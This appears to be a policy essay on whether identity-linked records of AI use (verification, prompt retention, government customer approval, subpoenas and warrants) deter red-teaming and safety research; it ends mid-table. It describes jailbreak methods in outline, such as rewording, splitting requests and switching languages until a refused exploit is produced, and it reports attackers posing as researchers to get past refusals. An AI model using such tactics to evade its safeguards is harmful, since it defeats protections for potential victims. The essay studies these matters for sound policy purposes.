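# Identity-linked AI use and its effect on red-teaming and safety research

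## The research at issue and the records that might deter it

Identity-linked AI use means using an AI model under a verified name. Some AI companies now ask certain customers for a passport or driving licence before unlocking particular capabilities, and in June 2026 the United States government itself approved the customers of one new model. Companies and officials who favour these checks want to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals and hostile states, and to find the culprit when that fails. The checks also leave records of who used a model and for what. Those records might discourage lawful research, because people who study how AI systems fail, or who use AI to study dangerous things, often type what a criminal would type.

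A researcher working alone might want to know whether a model's safeguards hold. She sets up a test server with a known flaw and asks the model for an exploit, code that uses the flaw to break in. The model refuses. She rewords the request, splits it into smaller steps, tries another language, and on the fortieth attempt gets working code, which she reports to the company. Her log contains an account name, timestamps, a run of requests for attack code and one success, and someone preparing to break into a hospital's network could leave the same log.

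Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests by risk for the automatic filters on its model Claude Fable 5, and it classes exploit development, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems) and red teaming as "high-risk dual use". According to Anthropic, the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who does the work and under what authorisation, and the text of a request can't establish either. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a milder example, the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could lead to a patch or a break-in. A stated purpose is weak evidence of intent, because attackers can make one up. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, described attackers who posed as security researchers and as students in hacking competitions to get past the refusals of Google's Gemini.

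### Terms

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. The term comes from war games, where the red team plays the enemy. In computer security, a red team has permission to attack, but AI researchers use the term more loosely. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) applies it to outside testers of released systems, whether or not they have the company's consent. The researcher in the example was red-teaming when she found a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Telling the company about it was vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to those who can fix it and often publishing it later.

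Longpre and colleagues base their account of good-faith research on a 2022 US Justice Department definition, under which security researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw; work "in a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public"; and use what they learn primarily to promote security or safety. They extend this to cover any unwanted behaviour that a company's usage policy normally forbids users to elicit. Whether someone meets the definition depends largely on what they intended and what they did afterwards, and a log of their prompts is poor evidence of either.

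A chilling effect is the deterrence of lawful activity by fear of being watched, punished or misjudged. Longpre and colleagues use the phrase more narrowly, for research that people drop or scale back because they lack legal and technical protection and the norms are unsettled. Displacement means moving an activity to a place where nobody records it, instead of giving it up. A tester might switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machine. A safe harbor is a promise or rule that shields people from penalties if they meet stated conditions. Longpre and colleagues proposed one for AI testers in 2024.

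### Three kinds of work, and who does them

Outsiders have found a good deal through adversarial testing, in which the model is the target. Longpre and colleagues list, among other findings, weaknesses in languages with little training data and ways to remove a model's safeguards by training it further through the company's own interface.

Security research done with models has a different target, usually somebody's software, and researchers use the model to find a flaw or prove that it matters. Whether they can do this work can depend on their identity. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 in 2026, it expected to block high-risk security tasks until it had better controls to limit access to "known good actors".

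Research on sensitive topics can leave a record that looks bad because of its subject alone, even when the research doesn't attack anything. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, opens with a question a virologist might ask about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The same question could be part of a plan to modify a virus so that it escapes the immune system, if an attacker had split the plan into parts that each look innocent. A scholar of extremism who asks a model to explain or imitate recruitment material is in a similar position. There are also few such researchers. Wybitul estimated, from data on how people use Claude, that a crude rule requiring verification for every pathogen-related query would affect 0.85 percent of queries. Wybitul uses the figure to argue that the burden would be light, but it also means that a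 company's total usage would hardly change if all of those people stopped asking.

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel sort testers by their distance from the company into its own staff, evaluators under contract, and third parties with no contract. Staff and contractors have permission, and the company already knows their names, so an identity check changes little for them. Among third parties, academics usually have the backing of an institution, which may have a lawyer, while independent testers often have no one to support them.

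*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) gives the best picture of how varied the people doing this work were at the start. It reports interviews with 28 people who were attacking language models in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, when formal red teams for such models barely existed. Their job titles included associate professor, penetration tester, artist, game designer, student and "inventory at a weed farm". Most were driven by curiosity and fun, with some concern about the harm models might do, and Inie and colleagues define the activity as limit-seeking and non-malicious. They recruited the people most active in online discussions and then followed those people's recommendations, so the sample will have missed anyone who kept quiet. Even with these vocal participants, they listed job titles separately from other personal details, because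 the combination would have identified people.

Some testers want to remain anonymous. Longpre and Appel urge companies to accept anonymous reports of flaws and to let the reporter stay in contact while the company reproduces and fixes the problem. An anonymous form gives less protection to a tester who verified their account with a passport, because the company could search its stored prompts for the ones in the report and identify the tester.

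### Four records and three holders

People who worry about "records of AI use" may have any of four things in mind, and the four reveal very different amounts.

Identity verification means checking who a user is, usually with a government document and sometimes a live photograph. The resulting file shows that a particular person has an account, but not what she did with it.

A list of approved customers can exist without any document scans. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported in June 2026 that OpenAI would open its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers the Trump administration had approved. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) described the arrangement as OpenAI letting the administration screen the model's users. OpenAI called the arrangement temporary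 and did not want it to become the long-term default. Officials running such a process learn who wants the model even if they never see a prompt.

Account metadata includes login times, network addresses, payment details, which model the customer used and how much, and any warnings or bans. It can mislead badly on its own, because a diligent tester can produce a burst of blocked requests late at night that looks like misuse.

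The prompts and answers are the most revealing of the four records. They are also the only record that might help clear a researcher, if the conversation shows her test set-up or her draft report to the company.

An identity-linked record is stored data that connects a verified person or organisation with their access to a model or with what they asked it. An approved-customer list is one example, and stored prompts become another when somebody can link them to a passport. Some programmes are designed to combine the two. Companies increasingly offer verified access, meaning wider or less restricted use of a model for people or organisations whose identity and purpose they have checked. In Anthropic's programme for security work, independent researchers and bug-bounty hunters, who earn payments for reporting flaws, apply to the company as individuals, prove their identity and describe their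 work. They must also accept data retention to get fewer refusals.

Different companies hold a user's passport scan and prompts. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an outside vendor called Persona collects and keeps the identity document and selfie. Anthropic sets the rules for their use and retention and can view them through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but it does not copy the images to its own systems. It discloses identity data to outsiders only where valid legal process requires it.

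The state is the remaining possible holder of these records. A government-retained record is an identity-linked record that a state agency holds itself or that the law requires a company to keep for it. When a company or its vendor holds the data by choice, officials have to ask for it, and the company may contest the request or have already deleted the file. An agency that approved the customers can keep its own list of them.

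### Why companies want names, and why researchers might mind

Some of the misuse is serious. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage, scanned email and remote-access systems across more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations, and its AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. In another case, criminals stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Anthropic passed intelligence to the authorities when it thought this was appropriate. A separate Anthropic study drew on 832 accounts the company had banned for breaking its cybersecurity rules between March 2025 and March 2026.

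A name gives investigators a lead after an incident, and the risk of being identified may deter some people beforehand. Wybitul relies on both effects and puts the cost of an ordinary identity check below two dollars per user. Checking names should also make bans harder to evade, since few people can get a new passport as easily as a new email address.

Identification can also help researchers. Wybitul argues that offering verification where a model would otherwise refuse leaves users no worse off, because they can still accept the refusal or show a document to get the answer. OpenAI makes a similar case, and concedes that restrictions meant to prevent harm have created friction for good-faith work. The argument is sound, but it only covers requests that the company was already blocking. If a company starts requiring a document for questions its model used to answer freely, legitimate users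 face a new burden, as Wybitul accepts.

The name on an account is also weak evidence of who used it and why. Attackers in Anthropic's threat report stole a company's API key, the credential that lets software use a model on the owner's account, and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. In a log, that activity would have appeared under the victim's name. An extortionist in the same report claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into. A verified account and a history of proper disclosure therefore don't prove good faith, so an investigator reading an honest tester's log has some reason to stay suspicious.

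The check puts the tester's real name on forty requests for attack code, in a file she does not control. She could lose an account she needs for other work, be accused of breaking the terms of service, or draw the attention of an official who takes the log at face value. Wybitul, who favours identification, acknowledges that linking real identities to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a university policy brief, found that none of the seven leading developers it examined offered comprehensive protection for outside testing.

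Longpre and colleagues report that testers delay or narrow their projects, choose tamer subjects and share findings only with close contacts. They base this on informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues, and the fears they describe concern suspended accounts and lawsuits. They do not compare testers whose identities have been verified with those whose identities have not, so their report cannot show how much verification adds to these effects. If it does add to them, part of the harm falls on the public, because unreported flaws do not get fixed. Anthropic endorses the view that defenders gain more than attackers do when researchers find and responsibly disclose vulnerabilities, and it invites outsiders to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review.

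### A chain of four links

The worry is a claim about cause and effect, and it has four parts:

1. A record exists that connects a researcher's name with her access to a model or with what she asked of it.
2. Officials can get that record.
3. Researchers expect harm from it.
4. They therefore do less work, or different work.

Records of AI use may fail to deter a researcher for several reasons. The company may have deleted her prompts, or she may have used an open-weight model on her own computer. Officials may lack the legal power to demand the records, or may ask too late. The researcher may know exactly what the company keeps and trust the company with it, or she may never have thought about it. She may also be frightened and carry on anyway.

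The numbered order is not strict. People can expect harm even when the facts don't support it, and someone who wrongly thinks that an agency reads her prompts may stop work just as surely as someone who is right. A short retention period or a strict warrant rule would make her fear unfounded without necessarily removing it. The company can also suspend her account without any official being involved. Statutes and retention policies therefore help establish whether a record exists and who can access it, but not what researchers believe. Surveys can measure belief, but showing that research has changed requires comparing what people did with and without the record.

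"Less or different work" covers outcomes that vary widely in how much they harm research. A tester might abandon a project, postpone it, pick a safer question, or tell friends about a finding instead of the company. A virologist who switches to an open-weight model might lose little if it answers her question well enough. A red-teamer loses more by switching, because testing a model on her own machine reveals little about the safeguards on a commercial system that millions of people use. But a penetration tester who shows her passport and then gets help that the model used to refuse may do more research than before, so an estimate of the net effect has to count her as well as the people who stayed away.

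## How AI use is tied to a named person or organisation

A named record of AI use often begins when a company asks a customer to prove who they are. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this, though they ask for different things. Some legislators want to make checks compulsory, usually to protect children, and China already requires real names for many online services. In June 2026, US federal officials took a direct part in deciding who could use certain new models.

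### Anthropic's checks on Claude users

Anthropic began verifying the identity of some Claude users in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* quoted a company spokesperson as saying the checks applied to "a small number of cases" where Anthropic saw signs of fraud or abuse. Anthropic's help page is broader, saying users may have to verify when they try to access certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. A tester who is asked for her passport after requesting attack code can't tell whether she is under suspicion or has tried to use a feature that requires a check from everyone.

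The check takes a few minutes. The user photographs an original government document with a phone and may also have to take a live selfie, which software compares with the picture on the document. Anthropic accepts passports, driving licences and identity cards from most countries. It refuses photocopies, digital licences, student cards and employee badges, so an academic can't use her university card and has to put her legal name on file. Organisations can verify by giving a legal name, an address and a registration number, but someone must also show a government document on the organisation's behalf, so the check leaves a record of at least one person.

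Persona, the vendor, keeps the documents and selfies on terms that Anthropic sets. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes the list of data in Anthropic's privacy policy. The list covers the image of the document and details such as its number and the holder's date of birth, a photo or video of the user, "facial geometry templates" (measurements from which software can recognise a face), and the result of the check.

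How long the data is kept is harder to find out. In what appears to be an earlier version of its help page, Anthropic said Persona was required to delete the data within limits set by Anthropic and by law. Neither that version nor the current one gives the limit in days. The current version also refers to "fraud prevention partners", where the earlier one named only Persona. A researcher who verified her account in April can't tell from the help page when her passport scan will be deleted or how many companies have handled it.

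Anthropic added the checks to its privacy policy, effective 8 July 2026. PPC Land, a trade news site, dates the new text to 8 June, four days before the government's order on Fable 5, so the order can't have prompted it. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the change applies only to consumer accounts (Free, Pro and Max). Other terms cover business plans and the Developer Platform, which programmers use to send requests to Claude from their own software, but Anthropic can still ask organisations for verification.

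Under the policy, Anthropic may ask for proof of age or identity "in certain circumstances", and Biometric Update found no explanation of what those were. Some users were angry, but the evidence for this is an AI-generated summary of a single Reddit thread, which described the community as "overwhelmingly against" the new policy. The summary is weak evidence of how many people objected, and it doesn't show whether any of them stopped using Claude.

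### From a verified name to stored prompts

A company that holds a user's passport scan and also keeps what they type has a record of research tied to a named person. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) describes a rule, in effect since 9 June, that the company stores prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days. The rule covers Fable 5, Mythos 5 and any later model that Anthropic designates as similarly capable.

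Consumers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already stored their conversations, and keeps them for five years if the user allows training on them. The change affected organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to store nothing. They now had to allow storage or do without the new models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that the policy had "real costs for us with customers", and defends it as a way to study and stop jailbreaks.

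Some attacks become visible only across many requests. Anthropic's example is a person who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. Red-teamers use the same method, so a system built to detect it will detect them too. Anthropic automatically deletes the stored data after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep the data or its automated safety systems have flagged it. The company calls these exceptions rare, which may be true across all customers, but they may still be common among people who test safeguards professionally, since the filters exist to catch prompts like theirs. Red-teamers therefore can't rely on the 30-day limit in the way that someone who uses the model to summarise contracts can.

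By default, no Anthropic employee can read stored conversations from these organisations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in controlled circumstances, for example after a flag, and the system logs each access in a form the reviewers can't alter.

Customers who use the models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud platform leave their prompts in the cloud provider's systems. A request from a business may carry only the business's credentials, in which case the name of the employee who typed it is in the employer's logs. Tracing a prompt to a person can therefore require combining records from an AI company, a cloud provider and an employer.

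### OpenAI's checks on organisations

Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) described Verified Organization, a process introduced in April 2025 that gave customers access to advanced models if they showed a government document. At the time, one document could verify one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now sets a stricter limit. An individual can verify only one account or organisation, and trying to verify more may lead to blocked access.

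That restriction affects honest testers who like to keep their work separate, as well as people trying to evade a ban. A freelance penetration tester might want one account for each client, or a spare account for risky experiments so that a ban there wouldn't lock her out of her main one, but she can verify only one account with her identity document.

OpenAI has two checks, business verification and identity verification, and a product may require either or both. For business verification, a customer should be ready to provide a legal name, an address, a tax or registration number if asked, and accurate information about its activities or intended use of the service. OpenAI may compare these details with official business or tax records and run a risk screening. The resulting file can contain a stated purpose as well as a name, so an investigator can later compare that purpose with the customer's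 prompts. This might help a security firm that had declared its testing work in advance, but a firm whose research had drifted from its declared purpose would have to explain the change.

OpenAI's staff can't override a result by hand, and the company gives no further details about individual decisions. A customer who fails keeps their existing access, so for most organisations the check is a condition of extra access only. This fits Wybitul's argument that verification need not leave anyone worse off. But OpenAI explains in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* that it occasionally asks individual users for a government document to confirm that they are eligible to use its services at all, and that it makes no exceptions. Vetted security researchers go through a separate programme.

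### The exposure of Persona's code

In February 2026, two months before Anthropic's checks began, security researchers found some of Persona's code publicly accessible online. Gioino (2026), in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*, reported that nearly 2,500 files were on a Google Cloud server connected to FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for US federal agencies. The files were front-end code, which runs in a website visitor's browser.

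According to the researchers, the files showed that Persona could run 269 different checks. Some compared faces with watchlists or looked for politically exposed persons, a term banks use for officials and others who might be open to bribery. Others searched for "adverse media" in 14 categories, including terrorism and espionage. The software then gave people risk scores. One researcher believed the server was part of a government verification system because of its link to FedRAMP and apparent references to intelligence programmes.

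Rick Song, Persona's chief executive, replied that the files were an uncompressed version of code already on every user's device. He didn't think it was good to have them online, but said the company hadn't considered this a major vulnerability. Each client chose which of the 269 checks to use. Song said Persona was applying for FedRAMP authorisation because it wanted to do more work verifying employees, and that it had no relationship with the immigration enforcement agency ICE or with Palantir, which supplies surveillance technology to the government. Users had suspected a connection because Peter Thiel co-founded both Palantir and Founders Fund, an investor in Persona. Biometric Update reported that Persona fixed the exposure and denied working with any federal agencies.

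Neither account describes a leak of users' passports or selfies. The files are good evidence of what Persona's software can do, but they can't show which checks Anthropic bought. Anthropic says it uses the data to confirm who users are and to meet its legal and safety obligations. Still, a terrorism scholar whose name often appears in news reports about terrorism would have reason to ask whether the "adverse media" search was switched on.

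In 2025 hackers obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 users of the messaging platform Discord through 5CA, a different contractor from Persona. Persona's clients can set a short retention period and publish it. When Discord briefly tried Persona's software, it told the users involved that their information would be stored for up to seven days and then deleted.

### Laws on age and real names

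Most proposals to make chatbot companies check their users aim to keep children off chatbots, and a company can check someone's age without learning their name. Discord, for instance, told users that the face scans it used to estimate age would never leave their devices and that it would receive only an age. A passport check reveals much more than age, even if the law requires only an age check.

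Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in the US Congress in October 2025. That version of the bill required chatbot providers to give every user an account and to establish the user's age with a government document or another commercially reasonable method. Providers could not rely on a date of birth that the user typed in. The bill required proof of age rather than identity, but a company that checked documents would also have collected users' names. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, required neither proof of age nor proof of identity when it was enacted. It obliges operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are talking to a machine.

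China's regulations on "deep synthesis", which includes software for generating text and images, took effect in January 2023. They require providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile phone number or an identity card number, and forbid them to let unverified users publish information through the service. Chinese phone numbers are registered to named people. The country's cybersecurity law separately requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, though these logs need not include the text of prompts.

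China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to warn or restrict users who break the law, keep the relevant records and report to the authorities. They also forbid providers to unlawfully keep prompts and usage records that could identify someone. Under these rules, the company holds the user's name and usage log, and is expected to report users it believes have broken the law. A researcher whose prompts look like misuse could be reported, depending largely on how readily the company concludes that a user has broken the law.

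### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a limited group of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify a number of software flaws, and in one case it produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report.

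On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter cited national security but gave no details. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department, which administers export controls. These controls normally restrict what companies may send abroad, but giving a foreigner access to technology inside the country can also count as an export. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order the first known use of these powers against a particular one of the most advanced, or "frontier", models.

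Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It had been verifying identities for two months by then, but only for a few users, and the checks accepted driving licences, which often don't show citizenship. Business customers would have been even harder to check, because their requests can come from internal tools and automated agents with no person logged in. Anthropic also had only roughly 90 minutes' notice, according to Quartz.

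The order gave companies a reason to compile a list of users, though it didn't require one. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to consider identifying which of their users had access to the two models and whether any were foreign nationals, and to keep records of when that access ended. A company that follows this advice creates a record of its staff's nationality and use of AI, even if the AI developer never checks passports.

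Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. It tested other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. It also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. However serious the jailbreak was, the kind of finding that red-teamers are supposed to report had led to the withdrawal of a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

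Access returned in two stages. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 26 June that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Anthropic described restoring access for "the approved set of providers". Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the group comprised more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's dates contradict some online accounts of a return on 18 June with nationality checks, and its published commitments include no such checks.

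As part of those commitments, Anthropic promised to notify the government when it identifies "significant jailbreaks or misuse patterns", to let officials see its reports on attackers before publication, and to give them early access to powerful new models and their safeguards. A tester who sends Anthropic a serious jailbreak should therefore expect the technique to reach the government. Anthropic did not say in its statement whether it would also share her name.

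Lutnick described the agreement more broadly. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, under the terms of a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic agreed to "report any malicious activity to the US government". Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic fell short. A duty to report "any malicious activity" could extend to a single account, whereas a company could report a "misuse pattern" without naming anyone. The threat of new controls also gives Anthropic a reason to report doubtful cases.

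The settlement also changed what gets flagged. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If those blocks count as flags under the retention policy, more harmless work will stay on file beyond 30 days.

### The approved customers of GPT-5.6

On the day Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for its trusted partners, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a smaller group. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* put the group at around 20 companies, each approved by the government. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would have to approve every customer. According to Quartz, the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science policy requested the restrictions. Quartz also quoted a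 memo in which chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that OpenAI said it shared names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI called its participation voluntary. Critics told them that an informal system with no published criteria and no appeal process would let officials favour some companies over others. Under such a system, a security firm that OpenAI proposed and the government rejected might never learn why, or whether officials had kept a record of the refusal.

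The preview lasted less than two weeks. Axios' *Scoop* reported on 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI a green light after further testing by CAISI, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and citing an executive order of 2 June that rules out mandatory licensing of AI models. That statement is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo. The dispute matters less for tracing records, because OpenAI had given officials its customers' names whether their answer counted as approval or feedback.

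The names listed were those of companies, and none of the reports mentions a list of the employees who would use the model. Independent researchers were not among those listed, so they had no access during those two weeks, and a record of their use could not have been what kept them from using the model.

### Reports of wider control

Ten days after the public launch was announced, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models. One source said that future limited releases would need explicit government approval of each partner. According to the report, the White House would choose the companies through Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. A White House official again denied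 that the White House was giving approvals and called all such contact with companies voluntary.

If the anonymous sources are right, a list like the one for GPT-5.6 would become a routine part of releasing a powerful model. The public can't check, because the government hasn't published the rules. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finalised a voluntary framework for the most advanced models in early August and declined to release it. The think tank argues that the framework is voluntary only in name, since other companies saw from the order against Anthropic what might happen if they refused. Adam Conner, who wrote the report, said in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the text was still unpublished and that it was still unclear which models it covered. Conner is a critic of the administration,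 and the argument about OpenAI's motives is an inference, but the secrecy is easier to establish. Because of it, researchers can't find out whether the government asks companies for customer names under the framework, or what happens to those names.

### Whose names governments hold

OpenAI gave federal officials the names of its preview customers. The government approved more than 100 companies and agencies for Mythos 5, so officials presumably know which they are. Both lists consist of organisations. The order against Fable 5 was aimed at individuals but produced no list of them, because Anthropic cut off all its customers instead of sorting them by nationality. Passport checks at Anthropic and OpenAI identify people, but those files stay with the companies and their vendors unless officials obtain them by legal process, such as a warrant or subpoena.

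None of these arrangements is a general state register of individual AI users, and no public information about them suggests that one exists. China's rules come closest in effect because they require providers to know who their users are, but the providers hold the records. An unpublished list could still exist. A government list that names an organisation can also identify a person, for example when a security consultancy has only one employee. With a larger firm, officials would first have to ask the firm who typed a particular prompt.

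## When governments can obtain the records, and when deterrence counts as a legal harm

An official who wants to know who typed a prompt usually has to get the answer from the AI company. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets out what the official must show first, with stricter requirements for more revealing data. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) traces the Act partly to senators' worry that data held by an outside computer operator might have no constitutional protection.

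### Subpoenas, court orders and warrants

A subpoena is a written demand for information, and an agency or prosecutor can often issue one without asking a judge. Under the Act, a subpoena is enough to obtain a customer's name, address, payment details, login times and network addresses. To get other account records that don't include message content, officials need a court order and must give the judge specific facts suggesting that the records matter to a criminal investigation. To read the messages, they generally need a warrant. A judge may issue one only if there is probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime.

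The text of the Act still lets officials obtain some stored messages with less than a warrant. In United States v. Warshak (2010), a federal appeals court held that this was unconstitutional for email, and since then big technology companies have generally insisted on warrants for content.

A person's name is therefore among the easiest records for a government to obtain. If a tester opened her account under a pseudonym, a subpoena might produce only an email address and some network addresses, but once she has verified her identity, it could produce her legal name. The rules for the passport scan are less clear, because Persona holds it and the Act may not cover identity vendors. If it doesn't, a subpoena might be enough for the scan too.

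As of May 2026, no federal court had settled whether prompts count as content, according to the Congressional Research Service. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that they do. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication, and they have treated words typed into a search engine as content. A prompt is hard to distinguish from either, and the model's answer conveys the substance of the exchange just as plainly. Investigators have acted as if prompts are content. The FBI, for example, used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

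OpenAI (2025) wrote the warrant requirement into its policy on government requests, which took effect in January 2026. The company promises to tell users before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional. Pfefferkorn found xAI's policy vaguer because it lists both subpoenas and warrants without specifying which data each covers. OpenAI's European customers deal with an Irish subsidiary, which requires an order authorised by a judge before it gives Irish authorities any user data. A researcher's name is therefore somewhat better protected in Berlin than in Boston.

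Warrants for a known suspect's chats are now fairly ordinary. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, report that in June 2026 a Manhattan judge refused to block a warrant for the ChatGPT records of a man charged with securities fraud. The defendant said he had used AI tools to research his own case, and the judge left him free to argue later that particular items were privileged.

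Intelligence agencies have separate powers. The FBI can use a national security letter to ask for limited information about a user's identity without a judge's approval, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the government to seek content as well. Companies may publish the number of these demands only as a range. Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 for 2024, so it may have received none.

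### Emergencies and voluntary disclosure

OpenAI may give officials data without legal process if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. The requesting agency has to explain why it has no time to get an order. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received ten such requests and disclosed data in response to one.

A company might also give records to the police without being asked. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8*, a short trade briefing, says that Anthropic's new policy for consumer accounts allows it to share conversations with law enforcement on its own "good faith belief", without a court order. I would not rely heavily on this second-hand summary of a legal text. Even if the summary is accurate, the Stored Communications Act still bars a service open to the public from volunteering customers' messages to the government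 unless an exception applies, such as an emergency, the user's consent or the protection of the company's own rights and property. Lawyers could dispute whether accepting a privacy policy counts as consent.

The same limits apply to Anthropic's agreement to report "any malicious activity" to the government. Anthropic could name the customer behind a jailbreak, or hand over her prompts, only under one of the exceptions.

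### Working back from a prompt to a person

In September 2025 federal agents obtained a warrant for the records of a ChatGPT user whose name they didn't know. An undercover agent had been chatting with the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The administrator described some of his ChatGPT prompts, including one asking what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and shared the replies. The warrant identified the account by that prompt, its approximate date and ChatGPT's responses. It ordered OpenAI to provide the user's names, login credentials, session histories and network addresses for April 2025, and OpenAI sent a spreadsheet.

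Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, thought this warrant was properly drawn because the agents had good reason to suspect one particular person and only one account was likely to have produced that exact exchange. The worry is about broader warrants. Suppose someone breaks into a hospital through a known software flaw, and the police ask an AI company for every user who requested an exploit for it that month. The list might include the attacker, but it would also include the hospital's own security staff, penetration testers, and the red-teamer who used that flaw as a test case.

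Lawyers call a demand of this kind a reverse warrant, because it starts from data and looks for a suspect. Such demands can multiply quickly. Google received its first "geofence" warrant, a demand to identify phones near a crime scene, in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Google eventually moved the location data onto users' own devices, so that it could no longer answer such demands. An AI company could likewise choose to keep less data. OpenAI could also invoke its policy that a request must "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue".

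### Orders to keep data

Deleting records protects a researcher only if it happens before someone tells the company to keep them. A government agency can do this by sending a preservation request, which doesn't require a judge's approval. OpenAI will then keep the data for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency renews the request, while officials seek the order or warrant they need to see it. Anthropic has a 30-day limit on storing prompts from its most capable models, so investigators have 30 days to send a preservation request, which then gives them considerably more time to build a case. Anthropic received seven preservation requests covering 29 accounts in the second half of 2025.

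Private litigation can have a much broader effect. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in 2025 a federal court ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT's output logs as possible evidence. According to Suarez and Mieczkowski, the order covered chats that users had deleted and sessions they had marked "temporary". It applied to these users even though they had done nothing to attract a court's attention.

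OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says its duty to keep new data indefinitely ended on 26 September 2025. The Times still wanted specific data from April to September preserved, and in November OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) objected to a demand for 20 million conversations. In January 2026 a district judge upheld an order to produce that sample with identifying details removed. The newspaper was seeking evidence about copyright, not trying to identify red-teamers. But if a retention policy includes the exception "unless the law requires otherwise", a lawsuit between other parties could extend how long a user's records are kept.

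### How often governments ask

The published number of government requests for OpenAI user data is small but rising fast. OpenAI received 71 requests in the second half of 2024 and 309 in the second half of 2025. The figures on its *Trust & transparency* page for the first half of 2026 add up to 794.

| Period | Requests for account data | Requests for prompts and answers | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
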